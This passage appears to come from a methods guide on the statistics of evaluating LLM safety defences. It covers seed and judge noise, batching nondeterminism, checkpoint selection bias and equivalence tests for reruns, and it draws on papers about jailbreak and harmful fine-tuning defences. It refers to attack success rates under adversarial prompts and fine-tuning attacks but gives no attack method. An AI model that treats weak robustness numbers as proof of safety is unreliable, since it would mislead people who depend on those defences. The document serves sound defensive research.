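The undefended model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had an attack success rate of 74%. At that rate, a phi of 0.62 between two attack runs means about 15 of 100 requests have a different result, while a phi of 0.926 between two gradings means about 3 do.

The variance of a rerun on fixed prompts is (1 − φ) times the binomial variance, so the attack runs had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points rather than the binomial 4.4. By the same calculation, the judge contributed about a fifth (0.074/0.38) of the variance between attack runs. This estimate is rough because the judge's φ of 0.926 is an average over several defences, from one replicate. Most of the remaining variance came from the attack's own randomness, but answer generation also contributed, since 6.3% of the answers differed when the researchers reran identical prompts at temperature zero.

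These figures depend on the defence. For a defence that queries the model on randomly altered copies of each prompt, phi between attack seeds averaged only 0.42. A noise estimate from the undefended model would have been too low for this defence, so the team should repeat the attack with the defence in place.

Phi is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. For the strongest defence, a classifier that left an attack success rate of 3%, the three comparisons between seeds gave phi values of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.31. With so few successes, a single changed label can change phi substantially. At such low rates, it is better to count the changed labels directly.

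Supposedly separate attacks can turn out to be the same one, as with TAR's overridden seed. An earlier version of *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used a shared random stream, so with some defences the attack replayed the same search, and the agreement between those defences was meaningless. After the correction, at most 2% of the attack prompts matched in any comparison between runs. A few lines of code comparing the stored prompts of two runs would catch this mistake.

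A very small test set can make the attack seed look important when it isn't. Monteuuis and colleagues ran attacks with five seeds on ten prompts, and for most configurations the results differed by at most 20 points, where each prompt is worth 10. At a true rate of 80%, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of five such results averages nearly 30. Chance variation in the answers and verdicts could easily produce the observed spread.

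A stable result on stored attack prompts is weak evidence of robustness to a new attack. The edited Mistral model in *From Detection to Refusal* had an attack success rate of 5.0% over the five generation seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When Chu and colleagues regenerated the attack against the edited model in a separate experiment, the rate was 38%. The five-seed test probably used prompts aimed at the original model, although the paper's description is unclear. Treating the 0.6 points as the uncertainty in the model's robustness would have missed a 33-point difference, which is more than 50 times as large.

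### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Identical prompts often produce different answers even at temperature zero, because of the rounding differences mentioned earlier. In Python, for example, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but when two candidate words are almost equally probable, a slight difference determines which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that word. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, when two answers to the same prompt differed, the typical pair was identical for the first 448 characters.

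In *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own output, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the noise comes from batching. They evaluated Qwen3-8B, before any such training, on 200 maths problems at temperature zero. With 64 requests in flight at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts (correct or incorrect) changed between two passes. When they sent the requests one at a time, 4 changed. The formula for two runs gives a standard deviation of √8/200, or 1.4 points, with batching and √2/200, or 0.7 points, without it.

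The test shows that batching caused most of the changes, at least for these problems on this hosted service. Xu and colleagues could not eliminate the other four. The provider may have combined their requests with those of other customers, or there may have been lower-level randomness that users cannot control. The same test would work for a defence, with harmful requests instead of maths problems, but the percentages would probably differ.

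Sending requests one at a time is a useful diagnostic, but it is slow, and deployed systems normally use batches. Testing at temperature zero can also hide harmful answers, because a model that gives them 40% of the time under normal sampling may refuse every time at that setting.

Serving conditions can also differ between sessions, so the last row of the table spreads the repeats over several days. Suppose three runs on Monday give 9%, 10% and 11%, and three on Thursday give 13%, 14% and 15%. Within each day the standard deviation is 1 point, so the difference between the daily averages has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.8 points. The observed difference of 4 points is about five times that, so something changed between the days, and with a hosted service it may have been the model.

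Results in *From Detection to Refusal* suggest a similar problem. The edited Mistral model had an attack success rate of 13% in one comparison with other defences and 5% in another. Chu and colleagues attribute small discrepancies of this kind in their paper to variation between seeds. But the standard deviation for this model is 0.6 points, so an 8-point gap needs another explanation, such as different attack prompts or software settings.

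### The frozen-model control

The untrained model in the batching test is a frozen-model control. This is an unchanged copy of a model that experimenters put through the same evaluation every time they evaluate the trained models. Since its weights never change, any apparent improvement or deterioration in its scores is noise.

In one such comparison, Xu and colleagues found that the frozen model had "lost" 9 problems and "gained" 6. Someone who knew only that the model had been trained could have concluded that training destroyed more ability than it created. Across three repeats of the two-pass comparison, verdicts changed on 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5% of the problems, so the amount of noise also varied.

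The control therefore needs to be measured more than once. Xu and colleagues examined a rule that counted a problem as newly solvable if a model went from no correct answers in 128 attempts to at least two. In one comparison of the frozen model with itself, the rule flagged none of 25 problems, a false alarm rate of zero. Over 110 comparisons between eleven evaluations of the same model, the rate was 5.8%.

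The control should also be measured as many times as the trained model, because each extra measurement can produce another chance result. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the frozen model four times instead of twice on a larger set of problems, the number of false losses rose from 5 to a typical 8.

These repeats need not take much extra work. The eleven evaluations came from training experiments that each began by evaluating the same untrained model. A team comparing several defences on one base model can get repeats the same way, by measuring the undefended model again for each comparison instead of reusing the earlier result.

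For a defence, the defended checkpoint is worth freezing too. A base model that complies with almost every request has little noise, because nearly all its pᵢ are close to 1. If the defence reduces many of those probabilities to 0.3, the attack success rate falls but the noise rises, so the base model would give a misleadingly small estimate of the defended model's noise.

### What a stable total can hide

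The 9 losses and 6 gains changed 15 of the frozen model's 200 verdicts, but lowered its overall score by only 3 problems, or 1.5 points. If d verdicts change and each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically about √d verdicts. For 15 changes, that is about 4 verdicts, or 2 points. A larger test has a steadier overall score even if the individual verdicts are just as unreliable. With 2,000 prompts and the same share of changes, 150 verdicts would change, but the net change would typically be about 12 verdicts, or 0.6 points.

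This is harmless if people use only the total, but it is a problem when a paper claims that a defence "fixed" certain requests or "broke" others. Suppose a new version of a defence blocks 9 requests that the old version answered and answers 6 that the old one blocked (invented numbers). If two evaluations of the old version differ on about as many requests, there is no evidence that the update changed anything, and reading the 15 answers for an explanation would be a waste of time.

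Averaging over many answers makes claims about individual prompts more reliable. Xu and colleagues selected 1,163 problems because the model solved them only some of the time. With one answer per problem at temperature zero, 18.9% of the verdicts on the frozen model changed between evaluations. When they used the solve rate over 128 sampled answers and ignored small movements around 50%, only 0.8% changed.

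### Why these repeats don't cover retraining

The probabilities pᵢ in the variance formula all belong to one checkpoint. Running more evaluations makes the estimates of these probabilities more precise, but retraining the defence produces a new checkpoint with different probabilities, so even a thousand evaluations of one checkpoint provide only one sample from the training recipe.

Under the strongest attack on RepNoise, one of three seeds gave a harmfulness score of 0.11, while the other two gave scores above 0.7. If the seed controlled training, someone who had only the safest model could have repeated the original fixed-order attack indefinitely and kept getting about 0.11, without ever seeing the higher scores.

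CBSE involves no training run, but the same limit applies. Chu and colleagues choose which neurons to amplify by comparing the model's responses to 51 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. When they repeated the selection with random subsets containing 80% of the pairs, the overlap between the selected sets averaged between 72% and 91%, depending on the model. So someone who repeats the procedure with other prompt pairs will get a somewhat different edited model, and the five generation seeds don't measure how safe that model would be.

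## Measuring the differences between training runs and checkpoints

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates the direction in which the weights would fit them better (the gradient), and moves the weights a short way in that direction:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient depends on the batch and on the current weights. If two runs receive the examples in a different order, their weights differ after the first update. The runs then calculate different gradients even for identical batches, and the differences build up. Different starting values for any added weights have the same effect.

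Two runs can finish with almost the same training loss and still differ in safety. The loss measures how well the model fits the training examples, and many sets of weights fit those examples about equally well but give different answers to an attack prompt unlike any of them. On a borderline request, a tiny difference in weights or rounding can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Neighbouring checkpoints of one run differ for a similar reason. Each batch shifts the weights to fit its own examples, so the attack success rate can fluctuate around any lasting trend. Many recipes reduce the step size towards the end, so the weights almost stop moving and the last few checkpoints are very similar. A second run could still have ended with different weights.

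### Spread across seeds and spread across steps

A simple model separates the two kinds of variation. For seed s at training step t,

measured rate = μ(t) + a(s) + b(s, t) + e(s, t)

Here μ(t) is the average over all possible runs at that step, a(s) is the lasting difference between this run and the average, b(s, t) is a temporary fluctuation, and e(s, t) is measurement noise. If these parts are independent, the variance across seeds at a fixed step is

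σₐ² + σ_b² + σₑ²

Within one run, a(s) is the same at every step, so it adds nothing to the variance across steps. That variance is σ_b² + σₑ², plus whatever any trend in μ(t) adds. The table illustrates this with invented attack success rates.

| Seed | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Final checkpoint | Standard deviation across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 0.8 points |
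| 2 | 15% | 14% | 16% | 15% | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 11% | 12% | 13% | 12% | 0.8 points |

The standard deviation across the three final checkpoints is 3 points, almost four times the spread within any run. A team that had only seed 1 could report 9% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over four checkpoints. Readers would then expect a retrained model to score between about 7% and 11%, but both of the other runs fall outside that range. Saving 40 checkpoints instead of four wouldn't help, because all 40 would have the same a(s).

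The spread across steps can also be larger than the spread between seeds. If the rate climbs from 10% to 14%, 18% and 22% during training, its standard deviation across steps is 5.2 points, even if every seed follows the same path. Subtracting the trend first removes this error, but the result still leaves out lasting differences between runs.

### Five seeds for every recipe

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of variation. They studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training rather than testing a new defence, but a defence test could use the same design.

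They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless sets of instructions and answers. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (complete passes through the data), which makes 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 checkpoints. Training Llama on its own answers to the same two sets of instructions produced another 50. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests, without an attack prompt, and used a classifier to judge whether the model had fulfilled them. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled.

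Fine-tuning with the original human-written answers raised harmfulness substantially for both models and both datasets with every seed. The size of the increase varied between seeds, most of all for Llama after four epochs on one dataset, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The paper reports a range for this case, so the standard deviation has to be estimated from it. In samples of five from a normal distribution, the range between the highest and lowest values averages 2.33 standard deviations. A range of 0.09 therefore gives an estimate of 0.09/2.33, or about 0.04 (3.9 points before rounding).

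Some of this variation is sampling noise, because the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. As the previous section showed, the binomial formula gives the most that independent sampling noise can contribute on fixed prompts. At a score of 0.775, that is √(0.775 × 0.225/440), or 2.0 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves √(3.9² − 2.0²), or 3.3 points, for training. At face value, most of the variation came from the training seed.

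But that estimate is too high, because it comes from the most extreme case. At this temperature there were 20 groups of five models: four combinations of model and dataset at five epochs each. Some groups will have an unusually wide range by luck, and choosing the widest range favours those groups. If all 20 groups had the same true standard deviation and varied independently, the largest range would average about 4.1 standard deviations instead of 2.33. The estimate would then be 0.09/4.1, or 2.2 points, which is barely more than sampling noise could produce.

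The second estimate probably corrects too much, because the 20 groups are not all independent. They form four sets of five, and the groups in each set come from the same five runs at different epochs. A typical standard deviation between 2 and 4 points fits the published range. Averaging the ranges of all 20 groups would give a much better estimate than using only the extreme case.

A team can separate training noise from measurement noise more directly by evaluating every trained model several times. If it evaluates each one m times and averages the scores, then

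variance between the averages = training variance + measurement variance/m

In an invented example, the average scores of five models have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Each average covers four evaluations, and repeated evaluations of the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated training variance is then 3.5² − 2²/4 = 11.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With few seeds the variance estimate can be negative, in which case the data show no training noise beyond the measurement noise.

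Fraser and colleagues evaluated one model from each recipe five times at temperature 0.7. The scores of the fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the original models, so a noise estimate from the original models would have been too small for the fine-tuned ones here too.

Some of their findings would have been easy to get wrong with one run. For example, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single model could have found the opposite.

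The choice of epoch could also reverse a conclusion. When Llama trained on its own answers to one of the question sets, it became safer than the original model after one epoch and slightly less safe after further training. Someone who kept only the first checkpoint would have reported an improvement. This change is part of μ(t), the average path of the five runs, so it isn't random noise between checkpoints.

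### A ranking that changed with the seed

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* introduces BECON and compares it with RepNoise. BECON changes an open-weight model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning makes less progress. After each fine-tuning attack, a classifier labelled the model's answers to 699 harmful questions, and the score is the percentage labelled harmful.

The main comparison used one seed to save computing time. RepNoise scored better at some attack settings, and the researchers repeated two of these (A and B in the table) with two more seeds.

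| Setting | Defence | Seed 1 (main comparison) | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| A | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| B | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| B | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

Only the first seed favoured RepNoise. It is tempting to conclude that BECON is better after all, but the new ranking needs a test too. At setting A the means differ by 6.8 points. The standard error of that difference is

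√(14.8²/3 + 1.7²/3) = 8.6 points

The difference is only about 0.8 standard errors. With three runs per defence and almost all the noise in one defence's scores, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 standard errors either side of the difference (using Welch's method, which allows unequal variances). The interval runs from 29 points in RepNoise's favour to 43 points in BECON's, so it is very little help in deciding which defence is better. At setting B, two of the three seeds favour BECON, but RepNoise has the slightly lower mean because its first score was so low.

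The evidence for a difference in stability is stronger. At setting A, RepNoise's variance is about 80 times BECON's. If two sets of three normally distributed results have equal true variances, the chance that the first sample variance is at least F times the second is 1/(1 + F). For a ratio of 80, that chance is about 1.2%, or 2.5% if either defence could have had the larger variance. At setting B the ratio is about 645, and the chance of a ratio at least that large in either direction is 0.3%.

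These percentages somewhat overstate the evidence. RepNoise's scores look more like a mixture of successes and failures than a normal distribution. The two settings may also share the same trained models, in which case they are not separate confirmations. The experiment's appendix mentions random seeds but does not specify whether they changed the defence's training, the attack or both. Still, RepNoise's own developers had found the same pattern, with one of three seeds withstanding their strongest attack, so this table is not the only evidence of its instability.

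The choice of settings also affects the result, because the researchers selected cases in which RepNoise had beaten BECON with the first seed. An unusually good score is likely to be followed by a worse one, even if the defence is no less stable than others, and including the unusual score increases the standard deviation. With the two new seeds, which don't have this problem, BECON leads by 16 points at setting A and 11 points at setting B, with little spread between the seeds. This is encouraging for BECON, but it comes from only two runs of each defence.

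RepNoise also had the lower score at two other attack settings in the main comparison, by 6.9 and 2.4 points. The researchers did not rerun those settings, or any where BECON was ahead. A fairer check would rerun all the settings, or a random selection, because the new defence can also lead by chance.

The standard deviations also help interpret other comparisons in the same paper. Booster, another defence, scored at most 3.15 points lower than BECON in five of six single-seed tests that varied the length of the attack. If Booster had the same standard deviation as BECON at setting A, 1.7 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √(1.7² + 1.7²), or 2.4 points, and a gap of 3.15 points would be well within the normal range. The five-of-six result is also weak evidence if all six attacks start from the same two defended models, because one lucky training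 run can put the same defence ahead in every test.

Seed noise also depends on what the experimenters test. In another experiment from the paper, a user mixes harmful examples into otherwise harmless training data. A simplified version of BECON lowered the harmful score by 10.9 to 26.6 points on three tasks, with standard deviations of at most 1.5 points over three seeds. This is convincing evidence of an effect, but someone who took RepNoise's 20 points as the usual amount of seed noise would have dismissed it.

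### A gap much larger than the seed noise

Three seeds can be enough if the difference is large and the runs agree. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, describe a defence that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They compared it with MAGIC, an earlier method of the same type, using three training seeds for each on Qwen2.5-7B. On adversarial prompts from a public test set called WildJailbreak, the attack success rates were:

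| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 21.2% | 18.1% | 19.7% | 1.6 points |
| DACE | 6.8% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 0.7 points |

The DACE and MAGIC means differ by 12.8 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.6²/3 + 0.7²/3), or about 1.0 point, so the difference is roughly 13 standard errors, compared with 0.8 for RepNoise and BECON at setting A. The 95% interval runs from about 9.6 to 16.1 points. The worst DACE run was more than 10 points better than the best MAGIC run.

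One of the three MAGIC results is the figure MAGIC's developers published, and the other two come from new training runs by Yu and colleagues. The published figure lies between the two new ones. This makes it less likely that Yu and colleagues trained MAGIC badly, which is a common worry when researchers rerun a competing method.

On harmless prompts from a test called XSTest, MAGIC complied with 94.2% and DACE with 94.1%. The gap before rounding is 0.03 points, much smaller than the standard deviations across the same seeds, which are 0.5 and 0.2 points. Yu and colleagues treat the gap as noise and claim only that their method preserved compliance.

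Most of their other comparisons come from single runs. They report that DACE improved on MAGIC in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful prompts, across three models. One of the 23 is the WildJailbreak result for a 14-billion-parameter model, where the rates were 7.5% and 7.6%. If the larger model had the same seed noise as the smaller one, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 0.7²), or 1.7 points. A gap of 0.1 points is therefore too small to show which defence is safer, but it counts as much towards the 23 as the 13-point gap between the published 7B runs.

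Repeating the training also doesn't remove errors that come from the judge. Qwen3Guard judged all six runs in the table, and it was also the classifier that rewarded the defending model during DACE's training. When Yu and colleagues rescored the main checkpoints with a different classifier, WildGuard, the rates were 46.7% for MAGIC and 25.7% for DACE. With GPT-4o as the judge, they were 26.2% and 25.7%.

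DACE was ahead with all three judges, but its lead was 13 points with one, 21 with another and half a point with the third. The gap is reproducible across seeds when Qwen3Guard is the judge, but that doesn't establish which judge is right. On this test set, the choice of judge matters far more than the choice of seed.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

If a team measures ten saved checkpoints on the test prompts, chooses the one with the lowest attack success rate for release and reports that rate, the figure will usually be too low.

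Suppose every checkpoint has a true rate of 10% and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected lowest result depends on how many checkpoints the team tries:

| Checkpoints measured | Expected lowest rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 4.4% |

With 20 checkpoints, the reported rate would be less than half the true one, even though all the checkpoints were equally safe. The effect may be smaller in practice, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts and so their errors are partly shared.

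Usually some checkpoints really are safer, and then part of the apparent gain is real. If the true rates have a standard deviation of τ across checkpoints and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ, the expected real share of the gain is

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

provided both are roughly normal. With τ = 2 points and σ = 3 points, the real share is 4/13, or 31%. The best of ten checkpoints would then appear about 5.5 points better than average and actually be about 1.7 points better. Choosing it is still sensible. The mistake is to report the measurement that led to the choice.

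*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested how much of the gain from selecting a checkpoint is real. It covered 75 training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each, using mathematics and common-sense questions, not safety tests. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, which makes careful selection look worthwhile.

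They then split the test questions into two halves, chose each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with that run's final checkpoint on both halves. Averaged over 200 random splits per run, the chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34).

Selecting checkpoints on a separate validation set (questions kept apart for this purpose) removes the bias from the reported number, but it did not reliably find a better checkpoint either. In 60 mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues selected checkpoints by their accuracy on about 300 validation examples. On the test questions, the selected checkpoints beat the final ones by an average of 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. They repeated the experiment on 12 new runs on common-sense tasks, with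 1,024 validation questions, and the gain was 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. These intervals rule out a large average benefit in these experiments, though selection may still help a little.

In the 60 mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave models that were on average 0.70 points less accurate than the final checkpoints. Any selection rule based on accuracy can look good compared with this one, so a team that claims a benefit from its selection rule should compare it with keeping the final checkpoint.

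The results may be different for defences. Safety can change a lot during training, as it did when Llama trained on its own answers, and a large τ makes selection more useful. The team can use the split-half test to check whether selection helps, and this requires no new model outputs if they have kept the label for every prompt and checkpoint. They choose the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate on half the prompts, then check its rate on the other half. Different wordings of one request should stay in the same half, because otherwise the checkpoint will be tested on requests that were also used to choose it.

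The simplest protection is to fix the rule for choosing checkpoints before looking at any test results, for instance by always using the final one, and to apply the same rule to every method in a comparison. If a paper reports the best of ten checkpoints for a new defence but the final checkpoint for the baseline, the new defence gains several points that have nothing to do with its quality. Choosing the best of several training seeds causes the same problem.

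### Averaging checkpoints

A team can average the attack success rates of several late checkpoints instead of choosing one checkpoint. Averaging smooths out temporary fluctuations and measurement noise, but it cannot remove lasting differences between runs.

In an invented example, lasting differences between runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, and fluctuations within a run, including measurement noise, have one of 3 points. The score of a single checkpoint from a single run then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points.

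| What the team averages | Calculation | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint of one run | √(16 + 9) | 5.0 points |
| Five checkpoints of one run, with independent fluctuations | √(16 + 9/5) | 4.2 points |
| Five checkpoints of one run, with a correlation of 0.5 between fluctuations | √(16 + 9 × 0.6) | 4.6 points |
| One checkpoint from each of five runs | √(25/5) | 2.2 points |

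The factor of 0.6 comes from the general formula for k fluctuations with a correlation of ρ between every pair, (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Some correlation is likely because neighbouring checkpoints often make the same mistakes on the same prompts, and five correlated checkpoints provide less information than five independent measurements. In this example, even an unlimited number of checkpoints from one run could not bring the standard deviation below 4 points. More training runs can, but they take more computing time.

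Averaging works best when the rate has stopped rising or falling. If the rate is still climbing from one checkpoint to the next, an average over the last five describes the model at an earlier point in training and makes the final model look safer than it is.

An average of the scores also doesn't describe any particular model. If five checkpoints have attack success rates of 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, the average is 10%, but the last checkpoint's rate is 14%. A team that publishes the final checkpoint should report that checkpoint's rate and can add the average as information about the training recipe.

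Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, unlike averaging their attack success rates, produces a new model. Its attack success rate may be higher or lower than the average of the originals, so the team has to attack and evaluate it separately.

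## Deciding whether a rerun matches the earlier result

People can agree about the noise and still disagree about whether a rerun matches the earlier result if nobody decided beforehand what would count as a match. Suppose a paper reports an attack success rate of 12%, and another team retrains the defence with the same recipe and gets 19% (invented numbers). The original team could call this a successful reproduction, while a critic could object that the rate is more than 50% higher.

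Three criteria are available, and they suit different situations.

| Criterion | When it fits | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Steps without randomness, such as counting stored labels | The same data went through the same calculation |
| New run inside the prediction interval of the earlier runs | One or a few new runs of a noisy experiment | The new result is unsurprising, given the earlier spread |
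| Difference smaller than an equivalence margin | Many runs on both sides | The averages are close enough for a stated purpose |

All three compare numbers, but a claim can fail even when its numbers match, as happened when Qi and colleagues reran the tests of RepNoise and TAR.

### Identical output

If a step involves no randomness, any difference between runs means that something changed, so no statistics are needed. The strictest check is to compare hashes. A numerical tolerance, such as agreement to 12 decimal places, is often more practical because it ignores harmless rounding differences between machines. Neither check suits a model's answers, which can vary even at temperature zero.

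A rerun has to match the original output, not just other reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment for AI agents where software tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 mid-task states, restored five copies of each with the same seed, and let a fixed script finish the task. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original, uninterrupted run in 9 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 states at a 20% rate.

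The saved file did not include the program's position in its stream of random numbers, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong position. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only final grades would not have revealed the fault.

### The prediction interval

Comparing noisy results requires the run-to-run standard deviation, measured by repeating the same stages as the rerun. If the rerun retrained the defence, this is the standard deviation across training runs. Suppose it is 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. Results of 12% and 19% differ by 7 points, which is 1.2 of these standard deviations. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time.

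If the original team made several runs, a prediction interval gives the range in which one new run should fall. For n earlier runs with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root represents the noise of the new run, and 1/n represents the uncertainty in the earlier mean. The multiplier t is larger than the usual 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For five runs it is 2.776, which `scipy.stats.t.ppf(0.975, 4)` returns in Python. With a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, the 95% interval is

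12 ± 2.776 × 4 × √1.2 = 12 ± 12.2

or about 0% to 24%. The rerun at 19% is well inside it.

A common mistake is to use the confidence interval of the mean instead, which is 12 ± 2.776 × 4/√5, or 7% to 17%. That interval estimates the recipe's long-run average. A single run varies much more than an average, so a correct rerun would often fall outside it.

Landing inside the prediction interval is weak evidence of a match, because the interval is so wide. If the second team's recipe really averaged 19%, a single run would still fall below 24% about 90% of the time. Even a recipe that averaged 24%, twice the original rate, would pass about half the time. More earlier runs help, but only up to a point:

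| Earlier runs (mean 12, standard deviation 4) | 95% prediction interval for one new run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% to 32% |
| 5 | 0% to 24% |
| 10 | 3% to 21% |
| 20 | 3% to 21% (slightly narrower) |
| Unlimited | 4% to 20% |

The range in the last row is still 16 points wide because a single new run is noisy, however well the original result is known. Averaging several new runs gives a more sensitive test. With five new runs and the same five earlier ones, √(1 + 1/5) becomes √(1/5 + 1/5), and the average of the new runs should fall between 5% and 19%.

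This criterion is also easier to meet when a defence is unstable. If the earlier runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval would reach 36%, and almost any rerun would count as reproducing the result. The formula assumes roughly normal noise, so it is unsuitable for a defence that works with some seeds and fails with others.

Many papers report only one run, which gives no standard deviation. The second team can then make five runs of its own and check whether the published figure falls inside the 95% prediction interval calculated from them. A figure outside the interval is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an error. If someone checks ten sound results this way, there is about a 40% chance that at least one falls outside its interval (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

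### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

Failing to find a significant difference between two results does not show that they agree, though researchers often treat it that way. A difference is usually called statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when nothing had really changed. The gap between 12% and 19% is not significant by this standard. With a standard error of 5.7 points, its 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or −4 to 18 points, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a retrained model that is 18 points worse.

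A rerun doesn't match the earlier result just because the difference between them isn't significant. The less data a team collects, the less likely it is to find a significant difference, so one run on a few prompts could easily miss a real one.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, a study of defences for models that accept images and text, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had designed their defence using 100 harmful requests, so they repeated the tests on 100 new ones. Two of the 32 comparisons between the sets showed a significant difference before correction for the number of tests, and none did afterwards. They conclude that they had not fitted the design to the first set.

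Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 32, so the data fit that conclusion, but they also fit fairly large differences. For rates near 50%, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 100 is about 7 points, so a gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant, or about 22 points after the correction. Better evidence comes from the most effective part of the defence, which lowered the attack success rate in all ten combinations of model and classifier, on both sets of requests.

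Zhang and colleagues are more careful about another group of tests, which compared results on the same requests with and without one component. Only requests with different outcomes are informative in such a test, and there were between 17 and 27 of these. If the component fixed two requests for every one it broke, the test would have detected this only 21% to 37% of the time. A reliable test would have needed 72 such requests, so they do not treat their non-significant results as evidence of no effect.

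### Smaller than an equivalence margin

To show that a rerun matches the earlier result, a team has to rule out differences large enough to matter. It first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match. If the margin is 5 points, the standard method tests separately whether the data rule out a difference of +5 points or more and a difference of −5 points or less. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5.

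Suppose each team makes 11 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the difference between their averages is 4 × √(2/11), or 1.7 points, and the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either way.

| Average of earlier runs | Average of new runs | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0% | 13.5% | −1.3 to 4.3 points | Match |
| 12.0% | 15.0% | 0.2 to 5.8 points | Undecided |
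| 12.0% | 20.0% | 5.2 to 10.8 points | No match |

The middle result is not significantly different from zero on the usual two-sided 5% test, but it is not a match either, so the teams need more runs. With 40 runs each, a difference of 2 points would be statistically significant and still count as a match, because its 90% interval would be about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

The number of runs needed on each side, if the true difference is zero, is

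n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)²/Δ²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success, with the 20% chance of failure split between the two sides. For σ = 4 and Δ = 5, this gives 2 × 16 × 8.57/25, or about 11 runs. It comes to about 12 if the teams have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Smaller experiments usually fail even when the two recipes are identical:

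| Runs on each side | Largest observed difference that passes | Chance of passing if there is no true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0% |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 26% |
| 8 | 1.7 points | 61% |
| 11 | 2.2 points | 80% |
| 20 | 2.9 points | 98% |

These figures assume that the standard deviation is known and that both teams can make more runs. For an old paper, the original team often can't. If the original result is an average of five runs, its uncertainty limits the chance of passing to about 75%, however many new runs the second team makes. If it is a single run, the 90% interval extends at least 6.6 points either way, so no number of new runs can show that the new average is within 5 points of the old one. The only solution is to run the original code again.

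The margin should depend on how people will use the result. A defence that lowered the rate from 60% to 12% would keep most of its benefit if a rerun gave 17%. If the defence had lowered the rate from 18% to 12%, a 5-point margin would still accept a rerun at 17%, where the benefit has almost disappeared. A buyer who cares only that the retrained model is not much worse can test just for an increase beyond the margin, which takes about 8 runs instead of 11.

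It is easy to underestimate how many results an equivalence test needs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe a proposed experiment, not yet run, with equivalence margins of 5 points. Their planned sample would give standard errors of 3.0 to 3.5 points, so a 90% interval would extend 5 to 6 points either way. They estimate that the margins require about 1,500 effective pairs of results, but the plan has only 400 to 550. An earlier draft claimed much better precision, which they now say did not follow from their own formula.

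### Drift from day to day

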